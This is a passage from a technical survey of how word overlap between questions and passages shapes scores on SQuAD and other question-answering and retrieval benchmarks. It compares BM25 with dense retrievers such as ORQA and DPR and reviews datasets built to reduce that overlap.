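People who avoid the passage's words may also ask harder or vaguer questions. In that case, some of the gap would remain even if the wording matched.

There is some evidence that hard SQuAD questions require outside knowledge more often than easy ones. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions by hand without knowing which group each came from. Four of the hard questions were ambiguous, compared with one of the easy ones. After excluding ambiguous questions and those with only one possible answer in the passage, they found that 11 of 23 hard questions required knowledge from outside the passage, compared with 5 of 22 easy ones. These numbers are small, and the hard group was not selected by wording alone.

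*Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in SQuAD 2.0 for large versions of BERT and related models. Questions that required commonsense knowledge made up 22% to 25% of those the models got right and about half of those they got wrong. The researchers then inserted the missing facts into the text from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and the models correctly answered some questions they had previously got wrong. But a fact that connects a word in the passage with a word in the question may also increase the wording the two share, so it is hard to tell whether the knowledge or the added overlap helped the models.

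A training experiment suggests that wording accounts for part of the gap. Shinoda and colleagues created 70,000 additional questions with less overlap by taking SQuAD's training questions and replacing words that also occurred in the passage with dictionary synonyms, such as "heterodoxy" for "heresy". When BERT-base was trained on these as well, its exact match on low-overlap test questions rose from 70.88 to 73.60, slightly above its score on high-overlap ones. On the development questions it rose by only 1.2 points, which left most of the gap.

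Training with synonyms helped, which suggests that ambiguity was not the only reason the low-overlap questions were harder. The gains are small, though, and some of the synonyms were poor. For example, one question about classified documents became "How many text file remain classified?"

Human scores for the same two groups would help to separate these explanations. If people also scored eight points lower on low-overlap questions, the gap would probably reflect the questions' difficulty or flaws in their reference answers. If people did equally well on both, the gap would be a weakness of the model. In between, the relevant figure would be

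gap due to the model = model's gap − people's gap

Neither Sugawara's team nor Shinoda's tested people on its two sets of questions. Doing so would have required little new data, since every SQuAD development question already has answers from at least three workers.

### Rewriting questions to raise the overlap

Rewriting a question while keeping its meaning is another way to separate wording from difficulty. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) did this for a test called ALSQA in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*. They started with SQuAD 2.0 questions that shared at most 40% of their content words, not counting names, with the relevant text. Five trained workers then rewrote these questions to share more than 85%, while a program checked the overlap.

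ALSQA has 365 questions, slightly more than half of them answerable. The model only has to decide whether the passage contains an answer. One passage reports that Edward the Confessor had set up Ralph as earl of Hereford. The question "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?" repeats "Edward the Confessor" and "earl", but the passage doesn't answer it.

A model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer will do well on the answerable questions and badly on the unanswerable ones. Bandel and colleagues therefore measured reliance on overlap by the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The table shows the results for two sizes of ELECTRA after one and six passes through the training data.

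| Model | Passes | Ordinary questions | ALSQA, answerable | ALSQA, unanswerable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 83.5 | 90.8 | 53.7 | 37.1 |
| Base | 6 | 83.5 | 90.5 | 54.6 | 35.9 |
| Large | 1 | 90.3 | 89.5 | 71.4 | 18.1 |
| Large | 6 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 72.3 | 18.8 |

The difference was about half as big for the larger model. It beat the smaller model by 17.7 points on the unanswerable questions and by 6.8 points on ordinary questions, so the improvement was largest where overlap was misleading.

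The paper's title also mentions longer training, but the evidence that it helps comes mainly from other tasks. When BERT-base had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, longer training cut the difference from 93.7 to 18.5. On ALSQA, longer training had almost no effect. The large ELECTRA model relied on overlap much more halfway through its first pass through the training data than it did later, so most of the change may have happened before the first measurement.

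A weakness of the measure is that a model would produce the same kind of difference if it tended to call questions answerable regardless of their wording. Comparing each rewritten question with its original would show the effect of the added overlap more directly.

### Overlap in other datasets

Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, looked at whether overlap also matters outside SQuAD. They trained BERT-base separately on five datasets and tested each version on all five. The datasets were SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA, TriviaQA (questions by trivia enthusiasts), Natural Questions (Google searches) and QuAC (one worker questions another about an article). The table shows the F1 scores.

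| Trained on | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On each dataset, the model trained on it did best. The other models' lower scores don't measure the effect of shared wording, because the datasets also differ in text length, answer style and the proportion of unanswerable questions.

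Sen and Saffari sorted the questions by overlap, using the same ratio as QCLO. The higher the overlap, the more of the five models answered an answerable question correctly. For unanswerable questions, higher overlap led to more errors, because it made the models more likely to give an answer when there was none.

If high overlap were merely a sign of an easy question, it should have helped with both answerable and unanswerable questions. The reversal is useful evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't prove that the models relied on a shortcut. People probably also find it harder to recognise that a question is unanswerable when it shares many words with the passage.

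Another of their tests put the sentences of each passage in random order. F1 fell only from 75.6 to 70.5 on SQuAD 2.0, but from 58.7 to 38.7 on TriviaQA, whose texts are much longer. Most SQuAD questions evidently don't require the model to follow a passage from one sentence to the next.

Sen and Saffari recommended discarding questions that a program can solve trivially through high overlap, which is close to what Sugawara's group had warned against. Reporting separate scores for high- and low-overlap questions seems safer, because it shows the weakness without removing any questions.

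### New questions written the old way

Miller and colleagues made the most thorough check of SQuAD scores in these years, but it could not expose the overlap artefact. Besides their questions on other kinds of text, they collected 7,938 new questions on 48 Wikipedia articles that SQuAD had not used, to find out whether years of competition had produced models that suited only the original test questions.

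Models scored on average only 1.5 F1 points lower on the new Wikipedia questions, and their ranking stayed much the same. XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while members of the research team, who had first practised on 500 training questions, fell from 95.1 to 92.4.

But the new workers followed SQuAD's procedure of writing questions with the passage in view. Their questions should therefore contain about as much borrowed wording, and hand labels support this. In a sample of 192 questions from each set, old and new, 39.1% used synonyms for words in the answer sentence. A model that relied on shared words would have done equally well on both sets. The replication shows that the scores hold for new questions of the same kind, but not how they would change if the questions were worded differently.

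In one small change to the procedure, the new workers wrote questions for at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article. If fatigue had caused much of the copying in SQuAD, the new questions should have been noticeably harder for models, but they were only slightly harder.

### Tests of recent models

BERT and ELECTRA are older models, and their gaps may not apply to current ones. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 newer language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,000 SQuAD questions. They used another language model to replace words in the questions and passages with synonyms, leaving the answers unchanged. F1 fell by 3.38 points on average, and larger models tended to lose less.

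They concluded that the models rely more on surface wording than on abstract linguistic competence, but the SQuAD results offer only modest support for this. In a second version, they rearranged the grammar of sentences but kept the words, and F1 still fell by 2.72 points. Replacing the vocabulary lowered F1 by only about 0.7 points more than rearranging the grammar did. Some substitutions may also have changed the meaning. In one example from another benchmark, Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities". And because the researchers reworded the passages as well as the questions, they did not control how much overlap remained.

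Rewording with synonyms changed the overall ranking of the models only slightly, but GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth place to twelfth on SQuAD.

In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid one relevant sentence in a long text and deliberately asked a question that shared almost no words with it. In one item, the sentence reports that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. To answer it, a model has to know that brandade contains fish. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) was right 99.3% of the time with short texts, but 69.7% of the time with texts of 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

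SQuAD's passages are only about 120 words long, so the result for short texts is more relevant. It suggests that a good language model no longer needs shared words to find a fact in a paragraph, at least when the surrounding text is unrelated. The lack of shared words may matter much more in longer texts, but length itself can also lower accuracy.

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted the same items to test thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on texts of up to a million characters. They required the models to cite the line that supports each answer, which can distinguish a lucky guess from a fact the model found. They varied the length of the text and the evidence in it, but did not compare questions with high and low overlap.

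## Searching all of Wikipedia for SQuAD answers (2019–2021)

Shared wording probably adds only a few points to a model's score when the model is given the passage, but it matters much more when a program has to find the passage first. In 2019, researchers at Google compared BM25, a standard word-matching formula, with a search method learned by a neural network. BM25 scored 13 points higher on SQuAD's questions but 7 to 19 points lower on three sets of questions from people looking for information. Shared wording could explain BM25's lead on SQuAD, but so could the fact that all of the dataset's questions come from just 536 articles.

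### SQuAD without its passages

In open-domain question answering, a program has to search a large collection for a relevant passage. Chen and colleagues used SQuAD this way to test DrQA, the system whose reading component relied so heavily on the question's words. They gave it the 10,570 development questions without the passages, and it searched about 5.1 million Wikipedia articles for the answers. Its search component chose five articles by TF-IDF, counting two-word sequences as well as single words, and its reading component picked the answer span from them.

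DrQA's exact match was 69.5 when it was given the passage, 49.4 when it was given only the right article, and 27.1 when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Roughly half of the loss therefore came from having to find the paragraph within an article, where many sentences are about the same subject, and the rest from having to find the article.

Some of the questions also don't make sense without their passages. One asks which AAA auto club, besides the Automobile Club of Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". Only someone who has read the passage knows what the divide is.

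Other questions are easy to trace to their passages, even among millions of articles, because they borrow the passages' wording. For example, the passage for "How many provinces did the Ottoman empire contain in the 17th century?" begins "At the beginning of the 17th century the empire contained 32 provinces". Few other texts combine these words, so a formula like BM25 will probably rank this passage near the top.

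People who write a question without seeing the text that answers it often use different words from the text. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The text that answers it describes an actor "portraying the villain Sauron". Word matching can't connect "bad guy" to "villain", and many texts mention *The Lord of the Rings*.

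### How ORQA searches

Dense retrieval is meant to handle such cases by comparing learned numerical representations of the texts instead of their words. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, presented an early system of this type called ORQA. It works as follows:

1. ORQA splits Wikipedia into about 13 million blocks of text, each a few paragraphs long at most.
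2. One BERT network, the block encoder, turns every block into a vector of 128 numbers. A second network, the question encoder, does the same for the question.
3. ORQA scores each block by the inner product of the two vectors: score(q, b) = q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + … + q₁₂₈b₁₂₈.
4. A reading component examines the five blocks with the highest scores and picks an answer.

ORQA can compute all the block vectors in advance because they don't depend on the question. Only the question needs a new vector at search time.

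The encoders are hard to train. Lee and colleagues gave ORQA only questions and answers, without marking which text contained the evidence. An untrained system would almost never retrieve a useful block, and it could also learn from irrelevant blocks that happen to contain the answer. For a question about how many districts Alabama has, for example, the answer is "seven", which also occurs in a sentence about seven states that tax food.

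They therefore trained the encoders first on an artificial task that needs no questions. Instead of asking for missing text, as an ordinary cloze item does, their *inverse* cloze task gives the network a sentence and asks which text it came from. In their example, the sentence says that the animals are slower than horses but have the stamina to outrun predators. The right text describes how zebras move, but the sentence never uses the word "zebra". The network has to choose the text from a batch of 4,096, and training raises the probability it gives to the right one:

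P(b | q) = exp(score(q, b)) / (sum of exp(score(q, c)) over all texts c in the batch)

The researchers left the sentence in its text in 10% of the examples, so that the network would also learn to match words. When they always removed the sentence, exact match on a set of Google searches fell by almost 10 points. When they never removed it, exact match fell by 6 points, to about the level of BM25. Shared words evidently help a learned search system too, but a system that learns only to match them does no better than BM25.

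### Who wrote the question

Lee and colleagues compared ORQA with BM25 on five datasets, using the same type of reading component for both. The datasets were SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions (Google searches), WebQuestions (questions from Google's autocomplete) and CuratedTrec (questions from older search logs). The table shows the exact match scores on the test questions and the biases the researchers identified in each dataset.

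| Dataset | Writer knew the answer | Writer saw the evidence | Software helped find the answer | BM25 | ORQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | no | no | yes | 26.5 | 33.3 |
| WebQuestions | no | no | yes | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | no | no | yes | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | yes | no | no | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | yes | yes | no | 33.2 | 20.2 |

ORQA beat BM25 on the three datasets whose question writers didn't know the answer, but lost to it on the two whose writers did. Lee and colleagues argue that people who already know the answer tend to include hints that someone looking for it couldn't supply. For example, a TriviaQA writer asked what L. Frank Baum called his home in Hollywood and added that Baum wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. SQuAD's writers also had the evidence in front of them, which further increased the overlap in wording.

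The pattern is suggestive, but it is based on five datasets, and BM25 led by only about two points on TriviaQA, where a better dense system soon overtook it.

The fourth column describes a bias that can work in BM25's favour. People who use a word-matching tool to find answers to real searches will mostly find texts that share words with the question. In *PolQA* (2022), which presents a Polish dataset, passages that people found by hand contained 35.6% of the question's words, while those they found using a word-based search contained 51.5%. In *BEIR* (2021), a dense system scored slightly below BM25 on searches about COVID-19 until people judged the documents that the original assessors had never looked at. It then scored 6.7 points above BM25. If the three search datasets have this bias, ORQA's measured lead on them may be too small.

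Individual answers show each method's strengths. For "how many senators per state in the us", BM25 retrieved a text about Georgia's state constitution, which led to the answer 56, while ORQA found the right text about the US Senate. But for a question about when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* was published, ORQA returned the date of an earlier book in the series. ORQA's vectors of 128 numbers can represent a text's general subject but have little room for a book's exact title.

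### The 536 articles

Lee and colleagues noticed that ORQA did much worse on SQuAD's test questions than on its development questions. They attributed this to SQuAD's small number of articles rather than to the wording. A search system trained on SQuAD learns to find texts from a few hundred articles, which may not help it search the rest of Wikipedia.

Their data split makes it possible to check this. The official test set is private, so they tested on the original development questions, which come from articles that do not occur in the training data. For their own development set, they held back a random tenth of the training questions, so ORQA had trained on other questions about the same articles. The table shows ORQA's exact match minus BM25's on both sets.

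| Dataset | Development questions | Test questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.3 |
| WebQuestions | +17.7 | +18.7 | +1.0 |
| CuratedTrec | +9.7 | +8.8 | −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | −2.1 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| SQuAD | −1.6 | −13.0 | −11.4 |

On the other four datasets, the difference between the methods changes by at most one point. On SQuAD, BM25's lead grows from 1.6 points (28.1 against 26.5) to 13.0. Most of BM25's lead on the test set therefore appears only when the questions come from unfamiliar articles, which is good evidence that the concentration of the data matters.

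The effect of shared wording could lie anywhere between the two figures. The remaining 1.6 points may understate it, because ORQA's training covered the articles behind the development questions, and that advantage could have hidden much of the benefit BM25 gets from the wording.

BM25's score rose by 5.1 points from the development to the test questions, although its formula doesn't learn from the training articles. The score probably rose because each test question has several reference answers, which makes an exact match easier to get. ORQA had the same benefit, but its score still fell by 6.3 points.

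Lee and colleagues strongly advised researchers to stop using SQuAD to train and evaluate systems that learn to search. They gave as their reason that its questions are concentrated in 536 articles, not that the questions and answers share wording. They also stressed that they listed the biases in their table as properties of the datasets rather than as criticisms, since it is unclear how anyone could collect unbiased data at a reasonable cost.

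### Dense Passage Retrieval

The SQuAD exception was even clearer in the next system, Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR). Karpukhin and colleagues dropped the inverse cloze task and trained two BERT encoders directly on pairs of questions and passages. DPR learns to give a question a higher inner product with its own passage than with the passages of other questions in the batch. Each question also has a negative example, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer. The vectors have 768 numbers instead of 128.

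The researchers split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 passages contains the answer. On Natural Questions, DPR scored 78.4% and BM25 59.1%. DPR beat BM25 on the Natural Questions development set after training on only 1,000 examples. It also beat BM25 on WebQuestions, on CuratedTrec, and on TriviaQA, where ORQA had narrowly lost to BM25.

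On SQuAD, BM25 scored 68.8 and DPR 63.2. With a reading component added, exact match was 38.1 for BM25 and 29.8 for DPR. Karpukhin and colleagues conjectured two reasons but tested neither. The first was that the question writers had seen the passage, and the resulting high word overlap gave BM25 a clear advantage. The second, which Lee and colleagues had already given, was that the training examples came from so few articles.

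Another of their results helps to separate the two. They also trained a version of DPR on the other four datasets combined, without SQuAD. Its top-20 accuracy on SQuAD was 51.6, which is 17 points below BM25. SQuAD's narrow range of articles cannot have harmed this version's training, so the gap must have some other cause. Training on SQuAD actually helped, as the version trained on it scored 11.6 points higher.

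### Separating the two causes

The other cause may be that dense systems do badly on any dataset they haven't trained on, rather than shared wording. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (Ram, Shachaf and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training DPR on one dataset at a time and measuring its top-20 accuracy on the others.

| Trained on | Training questions | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTrec | SQuAD |
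|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58,880 | – | 68.8 | 85.9 | 48.9 |
| TriviaQA | 60,413 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 87.9 | 55.8 |
| WebQuestions | 2,474 | 59.4 | – | 82.0 | 52.3 |
| CuratedTrec | 1,125 | 57.9 | 61.7 | – | 49.4 |
| SQuAD | 70,096 | 47.0 | 56.0 | 77.2 | – |
| BM25 (no training) | 0 | 62.9 | 62.4 | 81.1 | 71.2 |

Systems trained on Natural Questions or TriviaQA beat BM25 on WebQuestions and CuratedTrec without training on either dataset. On SQuAD, every version scored at least 15 points below BM25. A lack of training on SQuAD therefore doesn't explain the gap alone, and something about SQuAD's questions must favour word matching.

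SQuAD was also the worst dataset to train on. A system trained on its 70,096 questions did worse on Natural Questions than one trained on the 1,125 questions of CuratedTrec. The SQuAD version may have learned about too few articles. Training on high-overlap questions could teach a system to match words and little else, but this one evidently hadn't learned to match words in general. It did worst of all on a set of questions about named people and things, where word matching works very well, scoring 30.9 against 71.4 for BM25.

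The shared wording thus seems to put dense systems at a disadvantage when they are tested on SQuAD, while the small number of articles seems to make SQuAD poor training data.

The most direct evidence about the wording comes from Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval*. They trained a dense system to imitate BM25, using 37 million random Wikipedia sentences as queries and BM25's top-ranked passages as the correct results. To check that it had learned to match words, they shuffled the words of each question. The shuffling lowered DPR's top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions by 8.0 points and their system's by 0.1.

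They then joined the imitator's vectors to those of the DPR version that hadn't trained on SQuAD. Top-20 accuracy rose from 79.5 to 83.0 on Natural Questions and from 52.0 to 73.0 on SQuAD, where it slightly exceeded BM25's. Neither part had trained on SQuAD's questions, though the researchers used some of them to set how much weight each part received. The addition supplied little besides word matching, so word matching must have been most of what DPR lacked on SQuAD.

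ColBERT avoids the problem without imitating BM25. It keeps a separate vector for every word, finds the most similar passage word for each question word, and adds up these similarities. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2020) adapted it for question answering in *Relevance-guided Supervision for OpenQA with ColBERT*. After training only on queries from the Bing search engine, ColBERT reached a top-20 accuracy of 76.5 on SQuAD, compared with 71.4 for BM25. So the exception applies to systems that represent a whole passage with one vector, not to learned search in general.

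Training on SQuAD raised ColBERT's score further, to as much as 83.9, even though the test articles were new to it. SQuAD can therefore be useful for training some designs, and Lee and colleagues' advice about training was probably too broad. Their advice about testing is sounder, because scores on a test that rewards word matching so strongly are weak evidence of how a system will handle real searches.

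Scores on open-domain SQuAD are also hard to compare between papers. Wikipedia has changed since the workers wrote their questions, and many later studies searched a version from 2018. With one of its reading components, ColBERT had an exact-match score of 47.7 when it searched the 2018 version and 53.5 when it searched one from 2016.

### Word matching without the artefact

The way SQuAD's workers wrote their questions only partly explains BM25's success. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, generated questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, with templates such as "Where was [name] born?" Nobody looked at a passage while writing them. The table shows top-20 accuracy for BM25 and for a version of DPR trained on Natural Questions.

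| Question | DPR | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Where was [name] born? | 25.4 | 75.3 |
| Who is [name] married to? | 35.6 | 89.7 |
| Where is the headquarter of [name]? | 70.0 | 85.0 |
| What is the capital of [name]? | 77.3 | 90.6 |
| Average of all 24 templates | 49.7 | 72.0 |

DPR did well on names that occur often in Wikipedia and much worse on rare ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to how common a name was. In a question like "Where was Arve Furset born?", the name is nearly the only useful search term, and any relevant text almost has to contain it. This kind of overlap is unavoidable and occurs in real searches too.

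Training DPR on birthplace questions about other people raised its accuracy on the birthplace template to 73.9, close to BM25's. But its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 80.1 to 62.8, and it was still far behind BM25 on the templates as a whole. The template questions are also artificial, since they use names as they appear in the database and ask about obscure people more often than the public probably does. They show a weakness in DPR but not how often it would affect users.

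DPR's lead on the other datasets was also partly due to a weak BM25 baseline. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, repeated the comparison with their own search software and the DPR version that had not trained on SQuAD. Their DPR results nearly matched the original ones, but their BM25 scores were higher than the original BM25 scores on every dataset. The table gives top-20 accuracy.

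| Dataset | BM25, original | BM25, replication | DPR, replication | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTrec | 70.9 | 80.7 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 52.0 | 75.1 |

BM25 scored nearly seven points higher on average in the replication than in the original study. Ma and colleagues couldn't find out why, because the original team had not released its BM25 code. DPR still beat BM25 on every dataset except SQuAD, but its lead on TriviaQA shrank from about 12 points to 2.5. With a reading component added, BM25 scored slightly higher than DPR on TriviaQA, with an exact match of 58.8 against 57.5. The TriviaQA results are closer to what Lee and colleagues had found for questions whose writers know the answer.

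Combining the two methods beat either one alone on all five datasets, though the gain on CuratedTrec was not statistically significant. The original paper had found little benefit from the combination. The two methods find mostly different passages. On Natural Questions, only about 6% of the passages in their combined top-20 lists appeared in both. Word matching therefore helps even with real Google searches, whose writers were not copying from a passage.

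These results are for dense systems from 2019 to 2021, and newer ones are considerably stronger. In *The Fusion Tax* (2026), a recent dense model scores 0.892 out of 1 on the COVID-19 searches, while BM25 scores 0.459 or 0.656 depending on the software.

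## Datasets that changed the question writer's task (2018–2022)

SQuAD's question writers could see the passage and borrowed its wording despite a reminder to use their own words. From 2018, several groups changed the task. Some hid the text from the question writers or used questions from a search engine. This lowered the overlap, but many of the questions were vague or had no answer in the text. Others kept the text in view and paid workers for questions that a model got wrong. Those questions were harder, but models trained on them often did worse on ordinary questions.

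### Hiding the text

NewsQA's question writers had seen only a summary of the article. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) also hid the text from the question writer, but had the questions asked in a conversation between two online workers, a student and a teacher. The student saw a Wikipedia article's opening paragraph and the title of one of its sections. The teacher saw the whole section and answered each question with a span from it or reported that it had no answer. The conversation ended after twelve answered questions, after more than two unanswerable ones, or when either worker stopped. The dataset has 98,407 questions from 13,594 conversations.

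The paper gives no figure for word overlap, but its baselines suggest that word matching is of little use. A logistic regression that picked a sentence mainly by shared words and position had an F1 of 33.9, slightly more than the 31.5 of a method that ignored the question and guessed the answer's location from that of the previous answer. Always returning the right sentence, or no answer where there was none, would have scored 72.7.

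However, some of this is due to the conversation format rather than to hiding the text from the student. In a sample of 100 questions, 86 depended on their context, like "did he have any hobbies?" in a conversation about Augusto Pinochet. A program can't match "he" to a name by shared wording, whether or not the student has read the text.

QuAC cost 33 cents per question on average, compared with 12 cents for SQuAD, and about 20% of its questions have no answer in the section. People also disagreed more about the answers. In scoring, Choi and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% of questions with the least agreement, which raised human F1 from 74.7 to 81.1.

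The question writers for *TyDi QA*, which covers 11 languages, saw only the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article. They asked something they wanted to know that this text didn't answer. The question could be only loosely related to the text. For example, a writer who saw "Apple is a fruit" might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched Google for each question, took the highest-ranked Wikipedia article and had workers look for the answer in it.

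The TyDi QA paper measured overlap by counting the words that a question shared with the 200 characters around its answer, leaving out the 100 most frequent words. It compared TyDi QA with two datasets whose question writers had seen the text. XQuAD consists of 1,190 SQuAD questions translated into ten languages, and MLQA contains newer questions of the same type, also translated. The table shows the average number of shared words per question.

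| Dataset | English | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| MLQA | 0.91 | 0.61 | – |
| XQuAD | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.13 |

XQuAD's English questions come from SQuAD, so SQuAD has four times as much overlap by this measure. SQuAD's questions are longer, at ten or eleven words compared with seven, but their overlap per question word is still more than twice as high. The Arabic and Russian comparisons are less reliable because XQuAD's translators saw the question and the passage together and may have used the same words for both.

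The paper also argues that SQuAD's style of question has "very limited value" for training a model to answer questions like TyDi QA's. The English results don't support such a strong claim. A model trained on SQuAD scored an F1 of 73.4 on TyDi QA's English questions when it was given the right passage, and one trained on TyDi QA scored 76.8. The gap was much larger in the other languages, at 56.4 against 79.0 on average, but the SQuAD model's training also included no questions in those languages.

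The main drawback of TyDi QA's method is that many questions end up without an answer. Workers found no passage with an answer for 24% of the Arabic questions and 76% of the Kiswahili ones, partly because Wikipedia has less content in some languages. (The paper's text gives a range of 46% to 82%, which doesn't match its table.) Experts who checked a sample in Finnish and Russian found that 15% of the "no answer" labels were wrong.

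Other questions are open to interpretation. Someone who asks what sugar is made from may want a chemical formula or the name of a plant. In English, one person's short answers had an F1 of 54.4 when scored against those of two others. This rose to 84.2 when people were given the right passage and the unanswerable questions were left out. The higher score covers only passages that at least two people had chosen, so it is probably based on easier questions. But the gap suggests that people disagree mostly about where the answer is, or whether there is one, and less about which words to mark.

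### Using questions from a search engine

For *Natural Questions* (2019), Google researchers took questions that people had typed into the company's search engine. They gave each question to an annotator along with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. The annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer such as a name, or reported that the page had neither. The training set has 307,373 questions.

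Natural Questions items may share more wording with their answers than one would expect. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) labelled 100 questions from each of several datasets by hand. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57% of the SQuAD questions and 42% of those from Natural Questions. With such small samples, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 points. The comparison also covered only the Natural Questions items that resemble SQuAD's, with a short answer inside a paragraph.

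Search queries are also messy. According to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), the dataset's creators judged 14% of the questions to be bad. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) reports that, in a sample of 100 questions labelled unanswerable, 20 were not questions, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour", and four were too vague to answer.

Agreement between annotators is low here too. Google gives an upper bound of 76 for human F1 on the short answers, but this combines the judgments of 25 people. *TyDi QA* reports a score of 57 for a single person.

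### How the search tool adds overlap

In both TyDi QA and Natural Questions, annotators looked for the answer in an article retrieved by a search engine. Search engines rank articles higher when they share words with the question, so this step can bring back some of the overlap that the researchers wanted to avoid.

*PolQA* offers the best evidence of this effect because its annotators found passages for the same 7,000 Polish quiz questions in two ways. In one, they searched by hand, using any search terms they liked. In the other, BM25 picked 100 candidates, a neural network reranked them, and annotators checked the top five. The relevant passages contained 35.6% of the question's words when annotators searched by hand and 51.5% when BM25 picked the candidates.

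This 16-point difference comes from the passages that BM25 favoured and probably also from the questions it failed on, not from the question writers. BM25 led to a relevant passage for 77% of the questions, compared with 90% for searching by hand, and it presumably missed more of those whose answers were worded differently from the question.

Even 35.6% may be too high, since the people searching by hand used Google or Wikipedia's own search function. Avoiding word-based search is slow, though. Finding a passage by hand took 75.5 seconds on average, while checking one that the software had selected took 13.6 seconds. *PolQA* recommends the faster method, which cut annotation time by 82%.

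### Making word matching unsafe

SQuAD 2.0 (2018) keeps SQuAD's original questions, with all their overlap, and adds 53,775 questions that the passages don't answer and for which shared words lead to a wrong answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues had workers write the new questions. Each had to mention something from its passage, and the passage had to contain a phrase of the type the question asked for.

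For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of certain whales, followed by the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The passage doesn't name the treaty, but a program that looks for a suitable name near the words "1937 treaty" will probably return "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

A program gets full marks on an unanswerable question if it declines to answer, and none otherwise. About half of the test questions are unanswerable, so a program that never answers has an F1 of 48.9. The best of the three systems the researchers tested scored 85.8 on the old version but only 66.3 on the new one. Human F1 fell only slightly, from 91.2 to 89.5, though these two figures aren't quite comparable because the first is for individuals and the second is for the majority answer of about five people. The gap between people and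 the system therefore probably grew somewhat less than the figures suggest.

The system now also had to decide whether each question had an answer, so the fall of almost 20 points doesn't show how much it had relied on shared words. A comparison with unanswerable questions generated by a program is more informative. The table gives the same system's F1 on development questions.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | F1 |
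|---|---|
| Real questions paired with another paragraph of the same article | 83.0 |
| Real questions with names, numbers or adjectives swapped by a program | 89.6 |
| New questions written by workers | 67.6 |

In each case, the system had trained on the same kind of question it was tested on. It had little trouble with the automatically generated questions, which tend to be off topic or altered in predictable ways. The workers' questions were more varied. Some swapped a name or used an antonym, while others added an impossible condition or asked about something the passage mentioned only briefly. About half of the systems' wrong answers to these questions exactly matched the phrase the worker had marked as plausible.

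The method also introduced some errors. Of 100 supposedly unanswerable questions that the researchers checked, seven had an answer in the passage.

### Writing questions to beat a model

Bartolo and colleagues accepted only questions that a model answered wrongly. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and marked the answer, and a model trained on SQuAD then answered the same question. If the F1 between the two answers was above 40%, the worker had to try again. Workers also saw an instruction to avoid the passage's words. The group collected 12,000 questions with each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (a stronger model of the same type as BERT).

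| | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest word sequence shared with the passage (average) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Attempts that beat the model (%) | – | 59.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| Questions that others could answer (%) | – | 88.0 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Human F1 on the test questions | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The longest shared sequence fell from three words to about two, and the hand labels changed far more. Only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF had an answer that appeared in the passage in nearly the same words, compared with 57% in SQuAD. The new questions more often required paraphrasing, outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

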